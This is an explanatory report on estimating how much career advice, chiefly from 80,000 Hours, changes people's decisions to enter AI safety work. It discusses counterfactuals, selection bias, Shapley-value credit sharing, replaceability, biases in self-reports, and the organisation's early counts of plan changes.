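# Measuring the influence of career advice on AI safety career choices

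## What it means for advice to influence a career

AI safety is the research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some people in the field study how to make AI models behave as their developers intend. Others draft rules for governments, run training courses, manage research teams or cover the subject as journalists. The field is small and young, with a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, according to estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

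Part of that growth came from field-building, or bringing people into the field and helping them progress in it, for instance through courses, fellowships, student groups and career advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded in 2011 and named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, gives free career advice. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Many people came to AI safety through this movement. 80,000 Hours has published estimates of its own influence for most of its history, which makes it the main case for studying how many careers change because of advice.

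### What an advising organisation does

Most of what 80,000 Hours offers reaches people it never meets. Its current strategy statement (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists a website, a book, a podcast and long videos about AI risk. Through a smaller set of services, it works with people individually or matches them to jobs. The job board lists vacancies that staff consider valuable. Headhunters work for employers. De Santis, recruiting for the headhunting team in 2026, explained that a hiring manager describes the role, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines the list. Advising is usually a single video call in which an adviser goes through the person's options, suggests next steps and often introduces them to researchers or hiring managers.

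80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also covered many others. In 2025 it decided to focus its proactive effort on AI. It explained in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most valuable intellectual work, might plausibly arrive by 2030, and that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms around it. Figures from before 2025 mix AI safety with biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and other causes, in proportions that vary by programme. Advisers were already prioritising people interested in AI before the announcement, while the podcast still covered a wide range of topics, so an advising figure from 2023 is more relevant to AI safety than a podcast figure from the same year.

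80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024 and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. It received 9,444 applications for advising and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. People spent an estimated 578,733 hours with its articles, podcast and other content. Because the $10.4 million paid for all of the organisation's work, including about $3 million of marketing, dividing it by the number of calls (nearly $8,000 per call) is not a useful measure of what advising cost. Advising is a small part of that work. The *Half-year update* for late 2025 lists 50 staff, four of them advisers, who planned to hold roughly 300 calls in total in the following quarter.

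### From a first article to useful work

Several things have to happen between someone reading an article about AI risk and doing good research on it some years later, and an outside observer can see some of them much better than others. The delays below come mostly from the notes that 80,000 Hours published with its December 2018 review, so they describe people moving into all of its causes, not just AI safety.

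| Stage | What the organisation can observe | When it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, listening or talking | Visits, listening hours, calls | At once |
| Considering a new path | Newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice; the thinking itself stays out of sight | Often after several years of reading |
| Changed plan | The person's own report, in a survey or a follow-up | About a year after joining the newsletter |
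| New job or course | Employer, job title, start date | A further 6 to 24 months, including the time it takes for the news to arrive |
| Useful work | Publications, policies, the opinions of colleagues | Years, with no clear end point |

Zac Kenton's case shows the whole sequence. In 2016 he was a doctoral student in theoretical physics who planned to stay in academia. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide and decided to switch to AI safety. He took a job as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues shared his interest, and then had an advising call. The adviser introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* now lists him as a research scientist at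 DeepMind.

The delays distort any comparison between recent advice and older advice. Of 267 people whom 80,000 Hours advised between 2014 and 2016, four had made a career change of its second-highest grade by the end of 2018. Of 219 people advised during 2018, one had. The organisation attributed the difference mainly to time, probably correctly, but that also means nobody could have told from those numbers whether the advice was getting worse. The average delays are also likely to be too short, because they leave out the slowest changers, whose changes had not yet been recorded.

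A job is firmer evidence of a person's career choice than an intention, since people don't always carry out their plans. But by the time they take the job, they have had two or three more years of conversations, courses and news about AI. Any of these might have influenced them, so it is often harder to tell why they made the choice.

### The half of the comparison that nobody sees

In this report, the influence of career advice on a person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is what the person does after getting the advice and *Y*₀, the counterfactual, is what they would have done without it. *Y* can be any outcome worth measuring, such as whether they work in AI safety two years later or how many years they spend in the field. Whether someone else would have filled the job anyway and how to share credit when several groups helped are separate questions.

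Career advice often changes much less than a person's whole career. Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, had already committed himself to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) when he applied for advice in 2017. He went on to a security studies master's degree at Georgetown University, and thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. The likely alternatives were a less prestigious master's in New Zealand or his old job, with the same long-term aim. So the advice may have given him a better way to pursue a goal he already had. Advice can also lead someone to enter a field sooner. 80,000 Hours (2019) reports that Michael Page, who left law and later worked on AI policy at OpenAI, estimated that the organisation had brought him into this kind of work two years earlier.

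A count of careers can therefore be a very poor measure of influence. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. *AI safety fieldbuilding* assumes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join, and so estimates their influence as equivalent to nearly 100 careers. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed percentage. At 1% it would be about ten careers, and at 50% several hundred.

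*Y*₀ can't be observed for someone who took the call, and better records don't help because they only describe *Y*₁ more exactly. Much of the evidence therefore comes from asking people what they would have done without the call. They know what other offers and plans they had, but their answers are still guesses.

How much influence advice had also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In 2018, 80,000 Hours compared each career with what would have happened if the organisation did not exist. That comparison is right for judging the whole organisation but not a single advising call, because most people who get a call have already read the website. When its staff calculated how many career changes came from each hour of advising, they warned that the result also included the effect of everything else 80,000 Hours did. To estimate the effect of advising alone, they would have divided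 the result by two or three.

The difference can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes a call before 2019 in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published work that they later regretted, because they thought it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. Other harms are harder to detect, since someone who reads an article, dislikes its tone and never thinks about AI safety again will not fill in a survey about it. 80,000 Hours conceded in its 2018 review that it could easily measure only the people its content attracted. It expected that it had put off too few people to cancel out much of the good. That may be right, but there is hardly any data on it.

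### Why people who get advice differ from people who don't

An obvious way round the problem is to use other people as a stand-in for *Y*₀, by comparing those who had a call with those who did not. This fails if the two groups would have had different careers anyway. Written out for averages:

gap between the groups = (advised people's *Y*₁ − advised people's *Y*₀) + (advised people's *Y*₀ − other people's *Y*₀)

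The gap in outcomes between people who received career advice and people who didn't combines the influence of the advice with the head start that the advised group already had. Suppose 30 out of 100 advised people work in AI safety two years after their advice call, compared with 5 out of 100 readers who never applied for one. The gap is 25 people. If 20 of the advised people would have been working in AI safety without the call, the advice accounts for 10 of the 25 and the head start accounts for the other 15.

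People advised by 80,000 Hours probably have a large head start towards high-impact careers before they receive any advice. Few people fill in a form about such careers unless they are already considering one. From these applicants, the organisation looks for people who make social impact a main career goal, know the basic ideas, want to work on problems such as AI risk and could excel in a demanding career. In 2018 it defined its best applicants, roughly the top fifth, partly by their chances of entering one of its priority careers. This is sensible for a service with few advisers, but it makes the effect of the advice very hard to measure, because people are selected partly on how likely they already seem to enter the careers that the advice is meant to lead to.

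Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones has the same problem, as does comparing one year with another. 80,000 Hours has recently raised its bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and has begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Later groups may well do better even if the calls have not improved.

People who receive advice do not always start with an advantage. Some ask for it because they are stuck, and they might be less likely to move unaided than equally able readers who are busy sending out applications. The 2018 selection criteria also included how much 80,000 Hours could help, which would favour such people. On balance, though, selection probably makes the advice look more effective than it is. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the organisation's largest funder, asked some of the people behind its best results more detailed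 questions, and several described a smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too optimistic, especially about people who already had ties to effective altruism, since that community often helps its members change career without an adviser.

### Activity and outcomes

Outcomes take years to appear, and no one can observe what a person would have done without the advice. Organisations therefore also track measures of activity that they can count within a month, such as hours of listening, numbers of calls and satisfaction ratings. These describe what the organisation does and how people receive it, while measures of outcome describe what people do afterwards.

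In 2024, users gave advising calls an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7. The average has barely moved since 2020, when it was 5.91, although the number of calls rose from 284 to 1,317. These high ratings don't show how many careers the calls changed. For example, a machine learning student who has already accepted a place on an AI safety fellowship might find a call reassuring and give it a 7. An economist might hear that his plan is weak, give the call a 4, and six months later apply for a job in AI policy that he had never considered before. Almost all the influence would come from the economist's call, even though it lowered the average rating.

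Average ratings also give the most important calls no extra weight. 80,000 Hours has estimated that about 70% of its impact came from a very small number of career changes. If that is even roughly true of the calls, a year's average rating could be the same whether the few most important calls went well or badly.

The advising page also reports that 95% of people advised would recommend the service and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something with higher impact. The second figure is closer to an outcome, but it still describes plans, as reported by people who chose to apply and then to answer. A person can also truthfully say that their plans improved after a call even if those plans would have improved without it.

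Activity can also grow while outcomes disappoint. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsored YouTube videos, and the results generally met or beat its expectations. Then an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the adverts were not bringing in its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its marketing budget to about $1 million a year. The same uncertainty about outcomes applies on a larger scale to its newer videos. The first long one, released in July 2025, had 5.1 million views within months and helped bring engagement hours for the first part of 2025 to more than double the total for 2024. If the delays were similar to those in 2018, the first reports of changed plans would have come in around the middle of 2026, and most of the jobs would come later.

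### Who needs the estimates

Advisers and their managers need estimates of influence to decide what to do more of. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advert for new advisers, lists among their possible duties analysing whether advising works and where to put more effort. Such analyses can lead an organisation to halt a programme. 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising, and restarted it in 2023, when there were more jobs to fill and the organisation knew more candidates.

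Funders need to know something slightly different, which is what more money would add. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* lists 80,000 Hours among its major grants in effective altruism. The funder, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic backer of AI safety work. An organisation's total influence can badly mislead such a funder. In 2018, the full 80,000 Hours team logged 1,713 points on its scale of impact, but the organisation expected that a single person who kept the website running and recorded results would still have logged about 1,100, largely because of earlier work.

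Job seekers also need the estimates, if only to decide how much weight to give an adviser's suggestion. They should remember that the success stories on an advising page come from applicants who passed the screening.

Researchers and organisations have tried several ways to estimate what people would have done without career advice. 80,000 Hours has counted the people who say it changed their plans, weighting each change by how much good it expects the change to do. Advising services and course providers keep records of the jobs that their users and graduates take. Coefficient Giving has asked people already in the field what led them there, and other surveys have asked similar questions of the wider effective altruism community and users of the advice. There are also a few controlled trials, which are especially informative because random assignment means that people who get advice were,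 on average, no more likely to enter the field beforehand than those who don't, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the advice.

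## Dividing credit when several influences were needed

People who enter AI safety can usually name several things that led them there. Suppose a physics student, Ines, joins a student group on AI risk, has a call with a career adviser, spends a summer on a research fellowship and then takes a job in the field. The group, the advising service and the fellowship all tell their funders how many careers they have changed. It is not obvious how much credit each should claim for Ines's career.

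### One career counted three times, or not at all

Suppose Ines would have stayed in physics if any one of the three had been missing. Without the group she would never have heard of the problem, without the call she would not have dared to apply for the fellowship, and without the fellowship nobody would have hired her. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of one career. Each organisation can truthfully report that it changed one career, and a funder who adds up the reports will count three career changes when there was only one.

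Something like this probably happens often. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published accounts she had collected as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving of how people came to the field. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told her that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a research mentoring programme where he worked out his plans. He also credited the philanthropists whose starting capital allowed him to try. MATS and the philanthropists might both be right to claim full credit for Apollo.

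*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* (2018), a post on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), argued that the separate figures are valid but should not be added together. We find the effect of the call by imagining a world without it in which the group and the fellowship still exist. The combined effect of all three, which is one career, comes from imagining a world with none of them. Because these are different comparisons, the separate effects need not sum to the combined effect.

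Adding up the effects can also give too little credit. Suppose that the group made no difference and that either the call or the fellowship alone would have been enough. Without the call, the fellowship would still have brought Ines in, so the call's effect is zero, and by the same reasoning so is the fellowship's. Sempere (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, in *Shapley values*. Neither made a counterfactual difference, since the other would have done it anyway. A funder who relied on these two zeros might close both programmes and lose Ines.

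Each comparison has to account for how the other parties would have acted in that scenario, which may differ from what they did. If the adviser had turned Ines down, the leader of her student group might have spent an evening persuading her to apply for the fellowship. In that case, the call would have had no effect on whether she entered, even though she needed it given how little the group leader actually said.

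### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. The rule avoids both the triple count and the zeros, and Sempere proposed that effective altruists use it instead of counterfactual impact.

Write *v*(*S*) for what a set *S* of influences would produce if no others were present. Here *v* is 1 if Ines would have entered AI safety and 0 if she would not. Now imagine the influences arriving one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which it raises *v* when it arrives. An influence's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. With *n* influences, the value for influence *i* is

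φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of influences that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of influences in *S*. The factorial fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

If Ines needed all three influences, nothing happens until the last one arrives, so in any given order the last one gets all the credit. Each influence comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its average share is one third. If either the call or the fellowship would have been enough, whichever arrives first gets all the credit. Each arrives first in half of the orders, so its average share is one half.

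A mixture of the two cases is probably more common. Suppose Ines needed the group and either the call or the fellowship. The group completes the set in the four of the six orders where it does not come first. The call gets the credit only in the order group, call, fellowship, and the fellowship only in the order group, fellowship, call.

| What Ines needed | Counterfactual effects | Their sum | Shapley values |
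| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group, call and fellowship | 1, 1 and 1 | 3 | 1/3 each |
| Call or fellowship | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 each |
| Group, plus call or fellowship | Group 1, call 0, fellowship 0 | 1 | Group 2/3, call 1/6, fellowship 1/6 |

The Shapley values always add up to the total, which is one career in every row. They also give equal shares to influences that play the same part and nothing to an influence that never makes a difference. The Shapley formula is the only one that has these properties and also allows the shares from separate projects to be added.

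They don't determine who should be on the list, though. If Ines counts as a necessary party to her own career, each organisation's share in the first row drops from a third to a quarter. If instead the advising service lists its website and its call as two necessary influences, its total share rises from a third to a half, though it did nothing more for her. In Sempere's invented example of a vaccination campaign, treating one government as ten agencies raises a charity's cost per vaccination from $0.40 to $2.20.

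### When sharing the credit helps

The best argument for Shapley values is that they give funders the right price. Suppose that each of the three programmes spends $20,000 per career, and that a funder would pay up to $50,000 for one more person like Ines. If she needed all three, each programme can claim full credit for her and report a cost of $20,000 per career, which is well below the funder's limit. But getting another Ines means paying for all three steps, which costs $60,000. Crediting each programme with a third of a career raises its reported cost to $60,000 per career.

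Now suppose that other donors have already paid for the group and the fellowship, both have room for her, and only the call is missing. The funder can spend $20,000 to get something worth $50,000, and should do so. But under the Shapley value the price still looks like $60,000 per career, so the funder would turn the call down. The 2018 post makes the same objection with a more extreme example, in which a $2 action would make a project worth $1 billion succeed. If the person taking the action would get only a billionth of the credit, credit-sharing makes it look like a waste of money.

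That post also used voting as an objection to dividing credit, but the objection is weaker than it looks because it discounts the benefit twice, as commenters pointed out. Suppose an election is worth $10 billion to society and ten million people vote for the better candidate. With a one-in-a-million chance of casting the decisive vote, voting is worth $10,000 on average. The objection divides the benefit among the ten million voters and then also multiplies by the chance of being decisive. That makes a vote worth a tenth of a cent, so no altruist should bother to vote. Dividing the benefit alone gives each voter $1,000, which still seems a good return on a trip to the polling station.

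How to divide credit depends mostly on whether the other parties have already decided what to do. In a reply to Sempere, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying Shapley values while the other parties' decisions are still "live". Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, agreed and argued that they usually are, because funders give year after year and each adjusts to what the others did last time.

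Manheim gives the example of three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team succeeds while the other two fail is only 12.5%. If every team values its work at 12.5% of a vaccine, the three figures add up to 37.5%, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. All three might therefore give up on a project that was well worth doing. The commenter tobycrisford replied that 12.5% is the right figure only for a team that knows the others will go ahead, and that teams with the same goal can talk to each other. The commenter also found a case where Shapley values mislead. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 with one or two attempts, but 1 with three. Yet each of the three teams has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so if every team joins whenever its share is positive, all three join and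 the world is worse off than if only one or two had.

For AI safety the problem may be easier than this debate suggests, because one funder often pays for several of the steps. Bergal lists MATS, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and university groups among Coefficient Giving's grantees. Such a funder can ask how many people the whole set of programmes brings in, and how many fewer would come if it cut each one, without splitting the credit for Ines. Shapley values seem more useful for checking that separate organisations' reports don't add up to more people than the field contains, or for sharing out a prize.

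Credit shares are also hard to calculate from real data. The formula requires an estimate of what would have happened under every possible combination of influences, and there are eight combinations for three influences and 1,024 for ten. Survey respondents are normally asked to guess what would have happened without one influence at a time. Dividing the credit requires many more of these guesses and does not make them more accurate.

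### A better chance or an earlier start

The examples so far have treated each influence as either bringing Ines into the field or failing to, but advice more often changes her chance of entering. Suppose the call raised her chance of entering AI safety from 60% to 75%. Its effect is then 0.15 of a career. Among 100 people like her, 75 would enter with a call and 60 without one, but nobody could tell which 15 entered because of it.

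An evaluator who looks only at successes can easily get this number wrong. If the 75 entrants were asked how likely they would have been to enter without the call, and all of them remembered their original odds, they would answer 60%. Crediting the call with the other 40% of each career would give 75 × 0.4 = 30 careers, twice the true figure. Assuming the call put nobody off, the 75 include everyone who would have entered anyway, so they are not a random sample of the 100. Sixty of the 75 would have entered without the call, so the right answer for an entrant is 80%.

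Advice can also lead someone to start a career sooner, as Michael Page thought it had in his case. Say Ines works in AI safety for 20 years, and without the call she would have joined the field a year later and left on the same date. The call added one year, or 5% of her career in the field. If an organisation counts her as one changed career, the same as someone who would otherwise have stayed in physics for good, it overstates the effect on her by a factor of 20.

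The extra year could be worth more than 5% if early work matters more. If each year of work is worth 10% less than the year before, the first of the 20 accounts for about 11% of the total. If the call instead shifts her whole career a year earlier, including her retirement, it helps only if work is worth more when done sooner.

Several people in Bergal's post say that outside influences sped up their path into the field. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would probably have found the field eventually, but thinks that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, guesses that without friends at Oxford, it would have taken about six months longer to start taking AI safety seriously. But Brewer adds that the earlier start led to a summer fellowship, so the two kinds of effect are hard to separate. A six-month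 delay can make someone miss an application deadline, and that person might then take a job elsewhere and never return to the field.

An apparent conversion can also turn out to be a speed-up. Someone who entered the field in 2016 because of an article might well have entered in 2023 without it, since AI risk was in the newspapers by then. The longer the follow-up, the more likely this becomes.

### Who would have had the job

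These figures are all about Ines, but her effect on the field also depends on who would otherwise have done her job. Suppose her work is worth 100 units a year and the runner-up would have done 80% as well. By taking the job, she adds 20 units a year at that employer.

The runner-up then has to do something else. If he takes a job that doesn't affect AI safety, the field's gain stays at 20. If he finds a safety job where he adds 50 units, the gain is 70. If he takes a post that would have stayed empty and does work worth 80, the gain is 100, as much as if nobody had competed with Ines. He may also displace someone, who displaces someone else, and the total depends on where that chain ends. To get Ines's net effect, we would also have to subtract the value of whatever she gave up.

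In its early years, 80,000 Hours used replaceability to show that the direct good someone does in a job can be much larger than the difference they make. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations hasn't saved 100 extra lives if another surgeon would have done most of them. Some readers concluded that they would achieve little in any job that other people wanted. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying the idea and worried that this had put people off high-impact jobs. It pointed out that an employer may leave a post empty if its first choice says no, that the first choice may be much better than the second, and that the second is free to do good elsewhere if the first takes the job.

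How much better an employer's first choice is than the second depends on how ability varies among applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) compared two simulated pools. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the top two applicants shrank as more people applied and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than the rest, the gap grew with the number of applicants, so a larger hiring round could make the winner harder to replace. If an employer hired ten people from the log-normal pool, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth as large as the gap between the top two.

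These results come from a spreadsheet simulation, and nobody knows which distribution fits AI safety jobs. Interviewers also misjudge candidates, and adding such errors to the simulation shrank the gaps. An 80% runner-up is a reasonable illustration, but it would be hard to rule out 50% or 98% for any particular job.

The runner-up's priorities matter too. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, another EA Forum post, argues that someone who takes a job an equally suitable candidate would have filled may mostly be contributing to whatever that candidate cares about. If Ines's runner-up goes to work on animal welfare, a funder who cares only about AI safety will see little gain, while one who cares about both will see more. He could instead join a company's effort to make AI more capable, which some people in the field would count as a loss.

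The Shapley value gives odd results in this case. If the three parties are the employer, Ines and the runner-up, and we ignore what the two candidates would do elsewhere, the employer gets about 63 of the 100 units, Ines 23 and the runner-up 13, even though he never did the job. The employer, which created the post, gets a larger share when there are more suitable candidates. In Sempere's version with three equally good applicants, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant about 8. These shares fairly describe what is scarce, but they don't much help someone decide whether to apply.

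These corrections multiply. If a call raises Ines's chance of taking the job by 15 percentage points, and her taking it adds 20 units because the runner-up leaves the field, the call adds 3 units on average (assuming her alternative had no value for AI safety). If the runner-up instead fills an empty post and does equally useful work there, her taking the job adds 100 units and the call adds 15 on average. Researchers can't use records of who took which job to distinguish these two cases. This is a particular problem for measuring the effect of headhunting, since employers who hire through a headhunter often have other candidates.

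### Neel Nanda's route into the field

Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind on how AI models work internally, gave Bergal an unusually full account of his career. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that led him to effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp on reasoning, and met people in the movement. At Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group and began to feel he should perhaps act on its ideas in his career. He still expected to go into finance, and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

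In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours. He came away thinking he had been too much of a perfectionist and should try things without first being sure about the rest of his life. The adviser also put him in touch with people doing the work. He already knew some of them but hadn't had the initiative to approach them.

In 2020 the pandemic made his planned master's degree unattractive. He nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships, at two academic institutes and at DeepMind. He thought the first internship had little direct use, but the year convinced him that he could have a career in the field. He was then offered a job at Anthropic, where he had an excellent mentor and found a kind of research that suited him. From then on, he says, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay.

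There are at least two reasonable readings of the call's role. Perhaps the advice to explore made him turn down Jane Street, and without it he would be a trader today. In that case, the call's counterfactual effect is his whole career in AI safety. Or perhaps his friends at Cambridge would have told him much the same thing a few months later, in which case the effect might be small or zero. He nearly took the finance job even after the call, which suggests that the call wasn't enough on its own, but it may still have been necessary. An outsider can't tell from his account which reading is right.

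Shapley values would require much more information. There are nine influences to count (the novel, the camp, the student group, the call, three internships, the job offer and the mentor), which makes 512 combinations, and Nanda could hardly say what he would have done under most of them. It is also unclear whether to count the pandemic, which may have mattered as much as the call but isn't something a funder could choose to fund.

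Some of these influences also led to others. The novel led Nanda to the movement, and the call may have led to the internships. Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, criticise the standard formula for ignoring this kind of causal structure. They write about explaining the output of AI models, but their objection applies here too. The formula averages over orders that could never have happened, such as the Anthropic offer arriving before Nanda had heard of AI safety. Using only the actual order has a different problem, because it gives all the credit to the last influence if every one was necessary, or to the first if any one would have been enough.

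Bergal chose people who were doing work she considered valuable, and she acknowledges that she picked the accounts to some extent. So we can't use Nanda's history to estimate how often a call matters this much. The survey of several hundred people in Bergal's post is better suited to that question.

### What "would you have done this anyway?" asks people to imagine

Suppose a survey asks Ines whether she would have entered AI safety anyway without her call. She first has to decide whether to imagine that only the call never happened, or also that she never read the articles that led her to it. Then she has to imagine what her friends would have said instead, which jobs she would have seen and how she would have reacted to the next few years of news about AI. She also has to imagine choosing as the person she was before the call, who knew less and may have wanted different things. Finally,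 she has to set a time limit, because "anyway" could mean that summer or at any point in her career.

Psychologists have good reasons to doubt that people can do this well. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what causes what. If so, Ines might credit a careers call partly because she expects advice to change careers, and overlook that her flatmate was applying for the same fellowship.

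A separate problem is that an outcome seems more likely once people know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. The people he told rated that ending as more likely than the rest did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Someone who has worked in AI safety for five years may likewise feel that they would have ended up there anyway, and give the advice too little credit. The two biases can push in opposite directions, so there is no simple correction.

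Neither study was about careers. People may explain a career choice better than a choice of stockings, because they spend months on it, discuss it with others and keep the emails. They are also likely to be more reliable about facts than about hypotheticals. Nanda knows that he had an offer from Jane Street and nearly took it, which is better evidence of what he would otherwise have done than a percentage he might supply years later. An advising service could collect such facts before the call by asking applicants which offers they have, what they plan to do next and how likely they think they are to enter the field. The answers about the future would still be guesses, but neither the call nor its outcome could have influenced them.

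## Counting changed plans from people's own reports

80,000 Hours first measured its influence by asking people who had used its website, coaching or events whether it had changed their career plans. It counted those who said yes and could describe the change, which took less effort than recording people's plans before advising them. Until late 2015, this count of "significant plan changes" was its main measure of its own success.

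### What counted as a change

To count as a changed plan in 2014, a case had to meet three conditions. The person had to say that the probability they gave to pursuing a certain mission, cause or next step had shifted by 20% or more. They had to attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours. There also had to be a plausible explanation of how the organisation had caused it, so staff looked for the new information that had changed the person's mind.

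80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* gives an example of the smallest shift that would count as a plan change. Someone thinks they have a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school. After they read an article on the 80,000 Hours blog, the chances become 75% and 25%. They were already leaning towards medicine and probably would have chosen it anyway. Even if they report the shift perfectly, the article has a one-in-five chance of changing what they do, so a plan change this small amounts to about a fifth of a changed career.

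Most respondents wrote one to three sentences about what they had intended before and after, both from memory. Nobody measured whether a shift exceeded 20%; staff treated any change in a respondent's favourite option as a shift of more than 20%.

80,000 Hours replaced the definition in time for its 2015 evaluation. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* explains that a 20% shift was hard to measure and didn't match what people ordinarily mean by changing their plans. Read literally, the old wording also covered someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of the option they already preferred, although staff had never counted such cases. It also did not distinguish between whether the advice had caused a change and whether the person credited the advice.

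To count under the new definition, a person had to tell 80,000 Hours that it had caused them to change their intended career path, and had to believe the change would increase the good they did over their lifetime. A student with no plans who settled on a path would count, and so would a mathematician who moved into economics or someone who kept the same job but gave away an extra 10% of their income. Someone who only felt surer of an existing decision would not count, and neither would someone who changed their mind about which problem was most pressing but didn't change their job, their work within it or their donations.

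Staff could apply this rule every month without much argument. They left the harder questions, such as whether the new plans were really better and whether other groups would have caused them anyway, to a separate evaluation every year or two. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the count is the number of people who credited 80,000 Hours with a change. The organisation didn't always describe the count this way, and announced its 2015 total under the title "We've caused 188 significant plan changes".

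### The 107 cases in the 2014 analysis

The 2014 analysis found 107 changed plans up to December 2013. Of these, 58 came from a survey, 20 from an evaluation of coaching, 19 from an earlier blog post and 10 from the staff's own knowledge.

80,000 Hours (2014) ran the survey in January and February of that year and received 206 responses. It asked people whether engaging with 80,000 Hours had caused them to significantly change their career plans, and added "Please be brutally honest." Sixty-six said yes. Staff removed five whose changes seemed too small or too vague and added four others, including two who had decided to donate much more.

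The analysis put 14 of the 107 changes in 2011, 34 in 2012 and 59 in 2013, though these dates are partly guesswork. Staff knew enough about 60% of the cases to make an informed estimate. For another 25%, they knew only when the person had discovered 80,000 Hours, and assumed that the change came six months later. They spread the remaining 15% across the years in the same proportions as the rest. The apparent growth from 34 to 59 therefore depends partly on when people first heard of the organisation.

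Causes were also hard to separate because many people named more than one. Coaching played a part in 46 cases, conversations with people met through 80,000 Hours in 45, and online reading in 43. The most useful evidence about articles comes from people who named reading as the only significant influence. The survey report lists 22 such people, or 37% of those who changed plans. The later analysis lists 37 people, probably because someone copied the percentage as a count.

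An appendix contains 27 case studies, each describing a person's background, earlier plans, new plans and account of what happened. Ten came from a random draw. Ben Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, chose another 13 as the most significant changes since July 2012. The last four cover "dedicated members", people who had also made doing good the main consideration in their careers and joined the effective altruism community. Roman Duda is in both the random ten and Todd's 13, so the studies cover 26 people.

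Only the ten cases chosen at random show what was typical, and they vary enormously, though each counts as one plan change. Sean Conley heard through a member of 80,000 Hours and its blog about a job at GiveWell, which researches charities, and was working there by the time of the study. Denise Melchin was still taking the maths degree she had always planned, but felt much less sure about an academic career and could now imagine taking a well-paid job to donate. Jacob Nebel heard a talk at Princeton, spent two months as an intern at 80,000 Hours and got help with a scholarship application. He then decided to use philosophy to study global priorities and the risk of human extinction.

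Close ties to the organisation, like Nebel's, were common. Five of the random ten had helped to set up 80,000 Hours, or had interned or worked there or at its parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Among all 107, the analysis lists 30 for whom working with the team or knowing it personally was important. An internship can change someone's career, but little can be learned from these cases about how an article or a single call affects a stranger.

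### From 218 answers to a total of 188

80,000 Hours ran its next annual survey from November 2014 to early March 2015. Its *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) shows how it turned the answers into a total.

| Step | People |
| --- | --- |
| Responses to the annual survey | 218 |
| Answered yes | 85 |
| Already among the 107 | −13 |
| Did not meet the criteria | −18 |
| New cases from the annual survey | 54 |
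| Added from ongoing surveys on the website | +17 |
| Added from coaching feedback forms | +9 |
| Added from staff knowledge | +1 |
| Added from the 2014 analysis | +107 |
| Total | 188 |

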